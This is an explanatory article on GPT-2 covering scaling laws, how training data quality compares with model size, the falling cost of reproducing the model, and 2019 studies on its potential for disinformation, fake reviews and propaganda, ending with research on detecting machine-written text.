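To test whether GPT-2 had mainly memorised its training pages, Radford and colleagues kept some of WebText out of training and compared the models' predictions on both parts. Perplexity was similar on the two and fell on both as the models got larger. If the models had mainly been memorising, the larger ones would have improved much more on the training pages than on the held-out pages. Predictions on the held-out pages were also still improving when OpenAI stopped training, so all four models underfitted WebText.

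This means that the 40 GB of text was not yet limiting GPT-2. A larger model, or the same one trained for longer, would probably have predicted WebText better. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder quoted by Willison (2026), said the original training took one week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, so there was room to continue. Later in 2019, the chip maker NVIDIA trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters. According to *Megatron-LM* (2019), the model reached a perplexity of 10.81 on WikiText-103 and an accuracy of 66.51% on LAMBADA. However, NVIDIA used a different collection of text, so these results are consistent with the prediction about WebText but do not test it directly.

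### What the comparison leaves open

The four models cannot be used to estimate how much WebText itself contributed, because OpenAI published no matching family trained on unfiltered pages. The models also differed in more than size. Radford and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters shift at each training step, by hand for each model. One rate rarely suits every size, so this was reasonable, but some models may have ended up with a better setting than others. A larger model also performs more arithmetic per token, so the comparison measures the combined effect of extra parameters and extra computation. OpenAI published only one model of each size, so readers cannot tell how much the scores would have varied if it had repeated the training.

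Size did not guarantee a good score either. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that a version of Google's T5 model scored 6.2% on LAMBADA, while a GPT-3 model of similar size scored 72.5%. Google had first trained T5 to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Using GPT-3's version of the test raised the T5 model's score only to 10.7%. These benchmarks are also weak evidence about the risk of misuse, which depends more on how credible people find the text. OpenAI later compared that credibility across the model sizes.

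Radford and colleagues concluded that a large language model performs well across many subjects and tests when its training text is also large and diverse enough.

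## Experiments that separate data quality from scale

Radford and colleagues varied the size of the model but not its training text. Later researchers also measured the effect of the text. Some trained hundreds of models on different amounts of similar text and fitted a formula to the results, which shows the extent to which more text can make up for a smaller model. Others kept the model the same and changed the text. Because OpenAI never published WebText, other researchers could not repeat GPT-2's training exactly, so their results are only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

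### Predicting loss from size and amount of text

OpenAI published formulas of this kind in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. The researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, an extended WebText that added Reddit links from January to October 2018. WebText2 contained 96 GB of text, or 22.9 billion tokens. They scored each model by its loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3.

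The loss followed two simple formulas:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^0.095

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. D is the number of tokens in the training text, and N꜀ and D꜀ are constants. The first formula applies when there is plenty of text, and the second when the model is large and training stops once the loss on held-out text stops falling. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 6%. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with only 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

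Quality does not appear in either formula because every model learned from pages that had passed the same 3-karma rule. The researchers also tested their models on other text, including books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Loss on this text fell as it did on WebText2, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. This shows that a larger model trained on pages chosen by Reddit users also predicts other text better, but not what would have happened if the researchers had trained on that other text. The evidence therefore supports their conclusion that performance depends mainly on scale for only one kind of training text.

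Two years later, DeepMind returned to the question of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. OpenAI's formulas implied that a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced much of the disagreement to OpenAI's use of the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in every run, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be.

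To test its scaling result, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had used about the same amount of computation, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher. Both models were trained on the same sources in nearly the same proportions, so the improvement came mostly from the amount of text.

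### A worked example for GPT-2

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss the model reaches after training.
- N is the number of parameters, this time including all of them, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E = 1.69 is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can foresee every word that a person will write.
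- A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For GPT-2, N is 1.5 billion, and D is about 10 billion if the model saw each page once. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, gets this figure by dividing WebText's 40 GB by four characters per token. The ratio of tokens to gigabytes in WebText2 gives 9.5 billion, which is close. The two terms are then:

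406.4 / (1.5 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.31

410.7 / (10 × 10⁹)^0.28 ≈ 0.65

The total loss is 1.69 + 0.31 + 0.65 = 2.65, so the limited amount of text added about twice as much loss as the model's limited size did. Ten times as many parameters would cut the size term from 0.31 to 0.14, lowering the loss by 0.17.

The formula does not include data quality, but a simple way to add it is to treat better text as more text. If each token is three times as useful, 10 billion tokens count as 30 billion. The data term then falls by 0.17 to 0.48, so on these figures, text three times as useful lowers the loss as much as a model ten times the size. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.31, the same reduction as from text ten times as useful.

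These constants have a known error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got noticeably different values (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366). One of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to two digits had made the error worse. With the corrected constants, GPT-2's size term stays at 0.31 but its data term falls to 0.46.

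The formula can also compare the four GPT-2 sizes. The table shows how much better a smaller model's training text would need to be for it to match a larger model trained on 10 billion tokens of ordinary quality.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 15B | 2.9 times as useful | 3.6 times |
| 774M | 1.5B | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 355M | 1.5B | 3.6 times | 4.9 times |
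| 124M | 1.5B | 36 times | about 1,700 times |

The last row is very uncertain, because better text would have to remove most or nearly all of the small model's data term for it to catch up. Even the lower end of that range is far more improvement than any filter is likely to achieve. By this estimate, a group with better text than OpenAI's could have matched the full GPT-2 with a model half its size, but not with one as small as the 124M model that OpenAI released in February 2019.

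The estimate assumes that the model sees each token once, but OpenAI probably went through WebText several times. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, concludes that the GPT-2 models trained on much more text than Hoffmann and colleagues would have recommended for their size. If the repeated passes helped as much as 40 billion new tokens, the original constants would give a data term of only 0.44. Text would then have to be 5.5 times as useful to match a tenfold increase in model size. DeepMind also used its own text and vocabulary, so the losses in this example do not predict losses on WebText.

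### Is better text the same as more text?

The example also assumes that quality multiplies the amount of text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) builds the same assumption into a formula with a separate quality term:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

Q runs from just above 0 to 1, and researchers measure the constant γ by experiment. When Q is 1, the formula is the same as DeepMind's. When Q is lower, the model needs more text to reach the same loss. The denominator D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so a given level of quality always multiplies the effective amount of text by the same factor, Q^(γ/β). The theory behind the formula defines quality as the absence of corruption, which it models as noise affecting each token. This definition fits garbled text and leftover menus well, but it captures little about whether one clean collection covers more subjects than another.

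A theory suggests that a fixed multiplier may be too simple. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the benefit of more text from how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model takes more preceding tokens into account, and how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. Suppose the uncertainty that remains after using n preceding tokens is proportional to n^(−g), and the connection between tokens at distance n is proportional to n^(−c). To detect connections at that distance, the model needs an amount of text proportional to n^(2c). With P tokens of training text, it can therefore use connections up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2c)), and the remaining uncertainty is proportional to P^(−g/(2c)).

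The exponent g/(2c) corresponds to β in DeepMind's formula. If the theory is right, two collections with different statistics could have different exponents, and the advantage of the better one would grow with the amount of text. A comparison at 10 billion tokens would then underestimate that advantage at a trillion.

The evidence is mixed on whether the kind of text used changes the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other collections, filtered web pages and computer code, and found that the best model size and amount of text still grew at nearly equal rates in both. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a later study by Bi and colleagues (2024), which found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

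### Changing the text and keeping the model

Google ran the experiment closest to the one missing from the GPT-2 paper. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced the T5 model and a collection called C4, which Google made by cleaning one month of Common Crawl. Hand-written rules removed duplicates, pages with offensive words and lines that were not sentences. The researchers trained the same model of about 220 million parameters separately on each of six collections, using about 34 billion tokens each time. They fine-tuned each trained model on standard tests, including GLUE and SuperGLUE for language understanding and SQuAD for reading comprehension.

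| Training text | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| C4 without the filter | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
| WebText-like | 17 GB | 84.03 | 81.42 | 71.40 |
| News sites only | 35 GB | 83.83 | 80.39 | 72.38 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 81.29 | 68.01 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 82.08 | 73.24 |

Cleaning the pages raised scores by between 1.8 and 3.3 points, although it removed almost 90% of the text. In the same paper, the researchers also trained a version of the model with half as many layers and parameters, which scored 2.4 points lower on GLUE, 3.3 lower on SQuAD and 2.9 lower on SuperGLUE. On these tests, then, cleaning the text raised scores roughly as much as doubling the size of the model.

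Google made the WebText-like collection by applying OpenAI's rule to pages that had already passed the C4 filter. Most pages never appear on Reddit, so one month of Common Crawl yielded only about 2 GB, and the researchers used twelve months. The model did slightly better when trained on the resulting 17 GB than on C4, which was 44 times larger. It must have gone through the smaller collection about eight times. The differences of 0.04 to 0.75 points are too small to show that Reddit votes improved on the cleaning rules, but they show that a small, selected collection could replace a very large one at this scale.

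The ranking also depends on the test. Wikipedia alone gave low scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, but adding books to it produced the best SuperGLUE score. English-to-German translation scores hardly changed, ranging from 26.55 to 26.98 across all six collections. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text, and Google fine-tuned it before testing, so these results are only indirect evidence about how fluently a model like GPT-2 writes.

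Microsoft went further and had a language model write some of the training text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters (slightly fewer than the largest GPT-2), on 7 billion tokens of text. Six billion came from web pages that the researchers selected for resembling a textbook, and GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote the other billion as textbooks and exercises. After further training on programming exercises, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, on its first attempt, and 55.5% of a second set called MBPP. A version with 350 million parameters still solved 45% of HumanEval.

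These are high scores for such small models, but they do not isolate the effect of text quality. The exercises resembled the test, and the text from GPT-3.5 carried over some of what a larger model had learned from far more text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), on Microsoft's next model, phi-1.5, allows a cleaner comparison. It describes a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained only on filtered web data. This version used 15% of a collection of cleaned web pages and outperformed Falcon-rw, a model of the same size trained on the whole collection. Adding text written by a language model then brought the results up to those of models five times as large. On HumanEval, the version trained only on web pages scored 17.2%, while phi-1.5, which had no general web text, scored 34.1%.

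FineWeb-Edu applies a similar idea without synthetic text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares models of about 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb, a general collection of cleaned web pages, or FineWeb-Edu, its most educational part. Training on the educational pages raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Both tests consist of exam questions, which gives an educational filter an advantage.

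DataComp-LM, also from 2024, turned this kind of experiment into a competition. Entrants receive fixed model designs and training programs and may change only the dataset. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 2.6 trillion tokens on the organisers' own filtered dataset, scored 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 points higher than the best previous model with public training data, with 40% less computation, though the two models differed in more than their training data.

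The proportions in which pages are mixed can matter even when all the pages are good. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes a method that sorts pages into clusters and uses small trial models to search for the best mixture of clusters. A model with 350 million parameters averaged 54.83% on a set of reasoning tests with the chosen mixture, compared with 52.17% for a random mixture and 53.78% for the best rival method. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 60.41% with the same method. Using the chosen mixture instead of a random one added 2.7 points, about half of the 5.6 points gained by nearly tripling the model's size.

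### How the choice of test changes the answer

Experiments by Thomas, who trains copies of the smallest GPT-2 model as a hobby, show how much results depend on the text used for testing. He trained one copy on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb and another on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, which is supposedly better text. On held-out text from FineWeb, the first had a loss of 3.94 and the second 4.17. The gap of 0.22 is more than a tenfold increase in GPT-2's size would reduce the loss in the worked example. The second copy probably did worse because it was trained on fewer of the shop pages, forums and advertisements that appear in FineWeb.

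OpenAI's original 124M model had a loss of 3.50 on the same test. It beat most of the copies, although they had 163 million parameters and were trained on the same kind of text as the test. Three later copies did better, with losses between 3.42 and 3.48. Thomas also fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions and had a stronger model grade their answers. The original GPT-2 models scored higher than the copies. Thomas later found a bug that had changed the order of the copies, but OpenAI's models still scored higher after it was fixed.

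WebText may be part of the explanation. Thomas doubted that Reddit votes were a strong sign of quality, since people upvote plenty of junk, and thought longer training was the more likely cause. The copies were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, following Hoffmann and colleagues, while OpenAI probably used many more. Comparing models, even ones of nearly the same design, therefore cannot show what WebText contributed unless they are also trained for equally long.

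### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Training the full GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy spent about $73 training a model that matched GPT-2's score on CORE, the average of 22 tests from DataComp-LM. The new model scored 0.2585 and GPT-2 scored 0.2565. He used nanochat, a short open-source program for training language models. According to nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, the run took 3.04 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

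The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. The lower hourly price accounts for a factor of almost 11, since OpenAI's 32 chips cost $256 an hour and the eight H100s cost about $24. The remaining factor of 55 comes from cutting the training time from 168 hours to about 3. Karpathy attributed the drop to better hardware, software, algorithms and data (FineWeb-Edu), but did not estimate how much each contributed.

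The new model needed less training text and fewer parameters than GPT-2. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, it trained for 16,704 steps of about half a million tokens each. The total was 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than a single pass through WebText. The published settings also imply that the model had about 730 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, which is roughly half as many as GPT-2. But Karpathy had also replaced much of GPT-2's design and training method, so the better text does not account for the whole reduction.

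Some of the progress clearly had nothing to do with the training text. When Karpathy introduced nanochat in October 2025, Willison reported that it took about 12 hours to pass GPT-2. It already used FineWeb-Edu then, so the later fall to 3 hours came from other changes. Code changes also sped up training in an earlier contest, modded-nanogpt, where entrants tried to train a model like the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss on FineWeb text as fast as possible. By May 2025, these changes had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3.

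Karpathy then kept a public list of records for matching the full GPT-2:

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise, faster arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | More text in each training step |
| Early March | 2.02 | New dataset, ClimbMix |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes found by an AI research program |

The largest single gain on the list came with a switch to ClimbMix, NVIDIA's dataset from the work on mixtures described above. Training time fell by 27% and the cost fell to about $48, according to nanochat. But Karpathy also went from 26 layers back to 24 and raised the number of tokens per parameter from 8.25 to 9.5, so the gain can't be credited to the dataset alone. The March record beat GPT-2 only narrowly. Karpathy repeated the run seven times and got CORE scores between 0.2512 and 0.2677. The average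 beat GPT-2, but only four of the seven runs did.

Karpathy had tried several times to replace FineWeb-Edu, with FineWeb and with datasets from DataComp-LM and the Olmo project, but the results got worse each time. Researchers had built all of these datasets with care, and some had done well in other comparisons. The value of a dataset evidently depends on the model, the length of training and the tests. Karpathy also found that changing the order of documents by shuffling parts of ClimbMix could improve the score slightly, although its makers had already shuffled all the documents.

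Reproducing the smallest GPT-2 model became cheap earlier. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes another of Karpathy's programs, which trained a model of that size on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. By then, people could rent the hardware and download good text for free.

### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Developers don't filter text as strictly as possible, because every filter also reduces the amount of text. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports this tradeoff in its tests of the filtering rules behind C4. The most effective single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, was to drop every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. FineWeb leaves this rule out because it removed too much text. All the other rules together performed better than that one and removed less.

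A developer with too little text can train on it more than once, as OpenAI probably did with WebText. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text. After that, each further pass helps less, until more training achieves nothing. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a version of DeepMind's formula that replaces D with a smaller number, D′, which counts repeated tokens at less than full value.

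*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) concludes that developers should know how much computation training will use before they choose a filter. The study concerned models that match images with captions, but the reasoning also applies to text. Suppose a filter selects 10 billion tokens from an archive of 200 billion, and the selected tokens are three times as useful as the average. For simplicity, suppose also that the first four passes over the data count in full and later passes add nothing.

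A developer with enough compute to train on 10 billion tokens should use the filter, because the selected text is worth 30 billion ordinary tokens. A developer with enough compute for 200 billion should train on the whole archive instead, because one pass over it is worth 200 billion ordinary tokens, while four passes over the selected text are worth 120 billion. A looser filter would probably work better than either choice for this second developer, since it could remove the worst pages and still leave enough text.

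OpenAI's choices fit this pattern. It trained GPT-2 only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but added filtered Common Crawl data for GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens.

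## How fluent text could be put to harmful use, and whether it could be recognised

To cause the harm OpenAI feared, someone would have had to use GPT-2 to produce a lot of text, steer it towards a purpose, get readers to believe it, and keep websites from recognising and removing it. In 2019 researchers tested each of these steps, some with GPT-2 and some with Grover, a similar model trained on news. A larger model helped with some steps, but well-chosen training text helped more with others.

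### Producing enough usable text

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, founder of the advocacy group Politiwatch, imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person writes the opening of a false news story, including the claim readers are meant to remember, and the model writes the rest. In Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of their 2019 article for *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that the details of the model's text hardly matter as long as it stays on topic and sounds trustworthy.

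GPT-2 could not reliably produce convincing text. Kreps and McCain gave the 355M model the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing. The *Appendix* (2020) to their later paper quotes a rejected continuation that moved from Kim Jong Un to Easter cakes and chocolate chip pancakes. A campaign that kept the same share would need about 6,700 drafts for 1,000 articles, and a person would have to look through all of them, though this is still less work than writing 1,000 articles. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues still thought it was difficult to get convincing messages from GPT-2 consistently without much human oversight.

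Kreps and McCain found gibberish mainly in the output of the less powerful model, so a larger model's output would have needed less sorting.

### Steering a model with chosen text

A prompt gives a user some control over the subject and tone of GPT-2's output, but little over its point of view. Fine-tuning gives more control. One of OpenAI's research partners, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, tested whether extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In that study, which appears in the report by Solaiman and colleagues, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie assembled four small collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection and examined about 50 texts from each model.

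There is no good measure of how ideological a text is, so the Middlebury researchers used indirect measures. They picked out the most distinctive words in each model's output and compared them with those of its source texts. Ordinary GPT-2 wrote about a wide mix of subjects, while the fine-tuned models used the vocabulary of their sources. A program then sorted all the output into four topics, and the texts grouped largely by ideology. Another sorting method gave a less clear result for right-wing extremism than for the other ideologies.

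These tests measure vocabulary and subject, so a text can do well on them without making a coherent argument. The right-wing model sometimes produced several lines supporting the opposite side, probably because one of its sources set out opposing arguments to refute them. The researchers also did not test whether the output would persuade anybody. They were more worried about volume, because groups that try to swamp online discussions need many comments that are roughly on topic, and the quality of each comment matters less.

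In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the 124M model on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, and separately on 560,000 reviews of local businesses from Yelp. Given a real review, the model wrote similar ones, and a second program discarded those that didn't match the original's sentiment, positive or negative. Before this check, about 67% of the fine-tuned model's reviews matched, compared with 62 to 64% for GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

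Adelani and colleagues generated fake reviews using only publicly available programs and the smallest GPT-2, so withholding the larger models would not have prevented this use. They also tested an older type of network, which matched the sentiment of the original review about as often as GPT-2 did. But the older network tended to write about restaurants whatever the customer had bought, and answered a complaint about a torn shirt with one about overpriced food. GPT-2 therefore added less risk than its results alone suggest, because automated fake reviews already existed and the new model mainly kept them on topic.

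### Grover, a model trained on news

In May 2019 Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover, a model that was easier to steer from the start, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They gave it the same design as GPT-2 and trained it in three of the same sizes, with 124M, 355M and 1.5B parameters. The training data was RealNews, 120 GB of articles from 5,000 news sites extracted from Common Crawl.

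Each article in RealNews comes with its website, date, authors and headline in separate labelled fields. During training, Zellers and colleagues varied which fields they gave the model, Grover, first and which it had to predict, so it learned to write any field from the others. Given a headline and the name of a newspaper, Grover could write an article in that newspaper's style. It could then generate an author's name and a more suitable headline.

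Grover has the same design and sizes as GPT-2 but different training text, so comparing the two helps show how much the training text matters. Zellers and colleagues tested both on news articles from April 2019, which were newer than anything in RealNews, Grover's training set. At 124M and at 355M, Grover's perplexity was more than 5 points lower than that of the GPT-2 model of the same size. Giving Grover the headline and other details lowered its perplexity by less than 1 more point. Most of the advantage therefore came from the training text, though RealNews was both three times as large as GPT-2's WebText and more similar to the test articles, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

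Solaiman and colleagues accepted that Grover's data made it more reliable than GPT-2 at writing believable news, but they thought GPT-2's more general training might make it easier to misuse in other ways.

Grover was also cheap enough for others to copy. Zellers and colleagues paid about $10,000 to collect the articles and about $25,000 to train the 1.5B model. A state or a well-funded political group could have afforded to do the same without waiting for OpenAI to release anything.

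### Whether readers believed the text

Kreps and McCain tested their three chosen GPT-2 texts in an online survey of 500 people. Everyone read the two genuine opening paragraphs about the North Korean ship, followed by either the rest of the *New York Times* article or one of the GPT-2 texts. The real article seemed credible to 83% of its readers, the most credible GPT-2 text to 72% and the least credible to 58%. According to Majalla, about a quarter of those who read the real article would have shared it on social media, as would a similar proportion of those who read the least credible GPT-2 text.

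The genuine opening and the choice of the best texts both favoured GPT-2, but the selection was less strict than it sounds. Kreps and McCain say in the *Appendix* that they filtered out stories with obvious factual errors, such as a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist, or a statement that "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the texts that participants read, and most readers still found these stories credible.

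With similar selection, texts from the 774M and 1.5B models seemed credible to about 75% of readers, which Solaiman and colleagues describe as statistically similar to the real article. Picking the best texts hides differences between models, however, since even a weak model writes well now and then. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain therefore repeated the test without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from a single opening sentence, and a simple program removed advertisements and unfinished sentences. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

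| Model | Average credibility | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | |
| 774M | 6.72 | about 0.6 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | about 0.2 |

The difference between the 774M and 1.5B models was not statistically significant, though a larger survey might have confirmed it. The 1.5B model's advantage came mostly from its best stories: 19 readers gave it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. OpenAI cited the small increase as one reason for releasing the 1.5B model. No group in the survey read a genuine article, so the results cannot show how close a score of 6.91 is to what human journalism would receive.

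The readers' comments help to explain why size made so little difference. One reader rejected a story from the 355M model because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others relied on gut feeling or thought their story seemed well researched. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested a machine had written their story. Solaiman and colleagues report that the larger models improved more in accuracy than in believability or clarity, but readers' overall judgement depended more on believability. Readers often explained away mistakes they noticed. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain make the same point about grammatical errors.

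Even the 124M model could write short reviews that people identified as fake little better than by guessing. Adelani and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to pick the one real review from sets of four. When the fine-tuned GPT-2 model had written the other three, the volunteers chose correctly 26% of the time for Amazon and 28% for Yelp, compared with 25% for guessing. They rated the model's Amazon reviews as slightly more fluent than the real ones and its Yelp reviews as slightly less. They saw only the first three sentences of each review, which left little room for a small model's output to contradict itself.

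Grover's training text gave it a different advantage, the ability to write propaganda that raters found more trustworthy than the human originals. Zellers and colleagues collected articles from known propaganda websites and had the 1.5B Grover model write new articles from the same headlines and details. Paid raters judged 100 articles of each kind, with three raters per article. On a scale from 1 to 3 for trustworthiness, the human propaganda scored 2.19 and Grover's scored 2.42. For ordinary news, the human articles scored higher.

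Raters judged trustworthiness by whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so their scores mainly measured style. Grover was trained on articles from thousands of established news sites and probably gave crude propaganda the tone of a newspaper. However, raters found that its articles matched their headlines slightly less well than the originals did (2.64 against 2.85).

### Whether belief changed anyone's mind

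A reader may find a story credible and still hold the same opinion afterwards. Kreps and McCain tested this with Miles Brundage of OpenAI in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). They chose immigration, which sharply divided Americans, and took articles about migrants from the *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press and Fox News. Participants read an original article, a version that the 1.5B GPT-2 model had generated from the article's first sentence, or that same generated version with a warning that it might contain false or machine-written material.

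People found the stories that suited their politics more credible, although the articles did not name the outlets. The warning made Democrats and Republicans more sceptical of the *Huffington Post* version. It had no effect on Democrats who read the Fox version, because few of them had believed it in the first place. None of the articles changed participants' views on how much immigration there should be or, according to the *Appendix*, their support for a wall on the Mexican border.

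Kreps, McCain and Brundage concluded that text can sound credible without persuading readers, at least on the subjects they studied. That limitation matters because most participants already had firm opinions about immigration, and a single article has little influence. A false report about an unfamiliar company or a local candidate might have had more effect. A campaign may also have aims other than persuasion. Kreps and McCain point out in Brookings that the Russian operation of 2016 tried to deepen existing divisions, and that a flood of dubious stories could lead people to stop listening to the news altogether.

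Later experiments measured persuasion with far more capable models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write messages on ten American political issues and showed them to about 26,000 people, as reported in *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025). The messages shifted opinions, but the best models were only slightly more persuasive than models with a tenth of their parameters or fewer. Most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject. GPT-2 often failed to do this, so size probably mattered more in 2019 than it does for models that already write coherently.

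A conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade than a single message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Both mattered more than increasing the model's size or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

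### How people and programs recognised machine-written text

Websites can limit the harm if they can tell which posts a machine wrote. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a display to help people spot machine-written text. At each point in a text, the 124M GPT-2 model ranks every possible next word by probability. The display colours the actual word green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple if lower.

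The method works because top-k sampling leaves out unlikely words, which people use regularly. OpenAI's unicorn story appears almost entirely in green and yellow, with no purple words. In the samples that Gehrmann and colleagues compared, human texts contained words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine-written texts.

Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing tested the display. Each judged five texts without the colours and, after a short tutorial, five with them, and had 90 seconds to decide. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%, more than the students scored without the colours. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every student judged the texts with colours second.

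One of the five texts in each round came from Heliograf, a system that *The Washington Post* used for routine sports and election reports. Without the colours, students mistook its articles for human writing 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those from GPT-2, the model OpenAI had withheld.

Programs did better than unaided readers. OpenAI's simplest detector, which looked only at how often words and pairs of words occurred, had to tell GPT-2's output from WebText pages. Solaiman and colleagues report these results, where guessing would give 50%:

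| Sampling method | 124M text | 1.5B text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, temperature 1 | 88% | 74% |
| Top-k, with k = 40 | 97% | 93% |

The larger model's text was harder to recognise, but the sampling method mattered at least as much. For the 1.5B model, restricting each choice to the 40 most likely tokens, a form of top-k sampling, raised the detector's accuracy by 19 points. Human readers, however, had more trouble recognising top-k text than text sampled more freely, according to a study by Ippolito and colleagues that Solaiman and colleagues describe. Top-k sampling removes the odd words that a person would notice, and a program can detect their absence.

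A short calculation shows why the absence is so noticeable. Suppose that a model uses nucleus sampling and draws only from the tokens that make up the top 99% of the probability. If a human writer's next token falls in that group 99% of the time, independently at each step, the probability that a whole text of n tokens stays inside it is:

0.99ⁿ

For 500 tokens, this is about 0.7%, so nearly every human article of that length will contain at least one token that the model would have excluded, while the model's own articles will contain none. A detector can use this difference only if it ranks tokens much as the generator does. Removing the cut-off does not solve the forger's problem, because Zellers and colleagues found that Grover's unrestricted text became steadily less like human writing as it got longer.

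### What made a detector accurate

Grover was good at recognising its own articles. Zellers and colleagues turned Grover and GPT-2 into detectors by training them further on 5,000 human-written articles and 5,000 written by Grover. The table shows each detector's accuracy on new articles.

| Detector | Articles by 124M Grover | Articles by 355M Grover | Articles by 1.5B Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
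| Grover 1.5B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Grover 355M | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Grover 124M | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 355M | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-2 124M | 81.8% | 73.2% | 67.7% |

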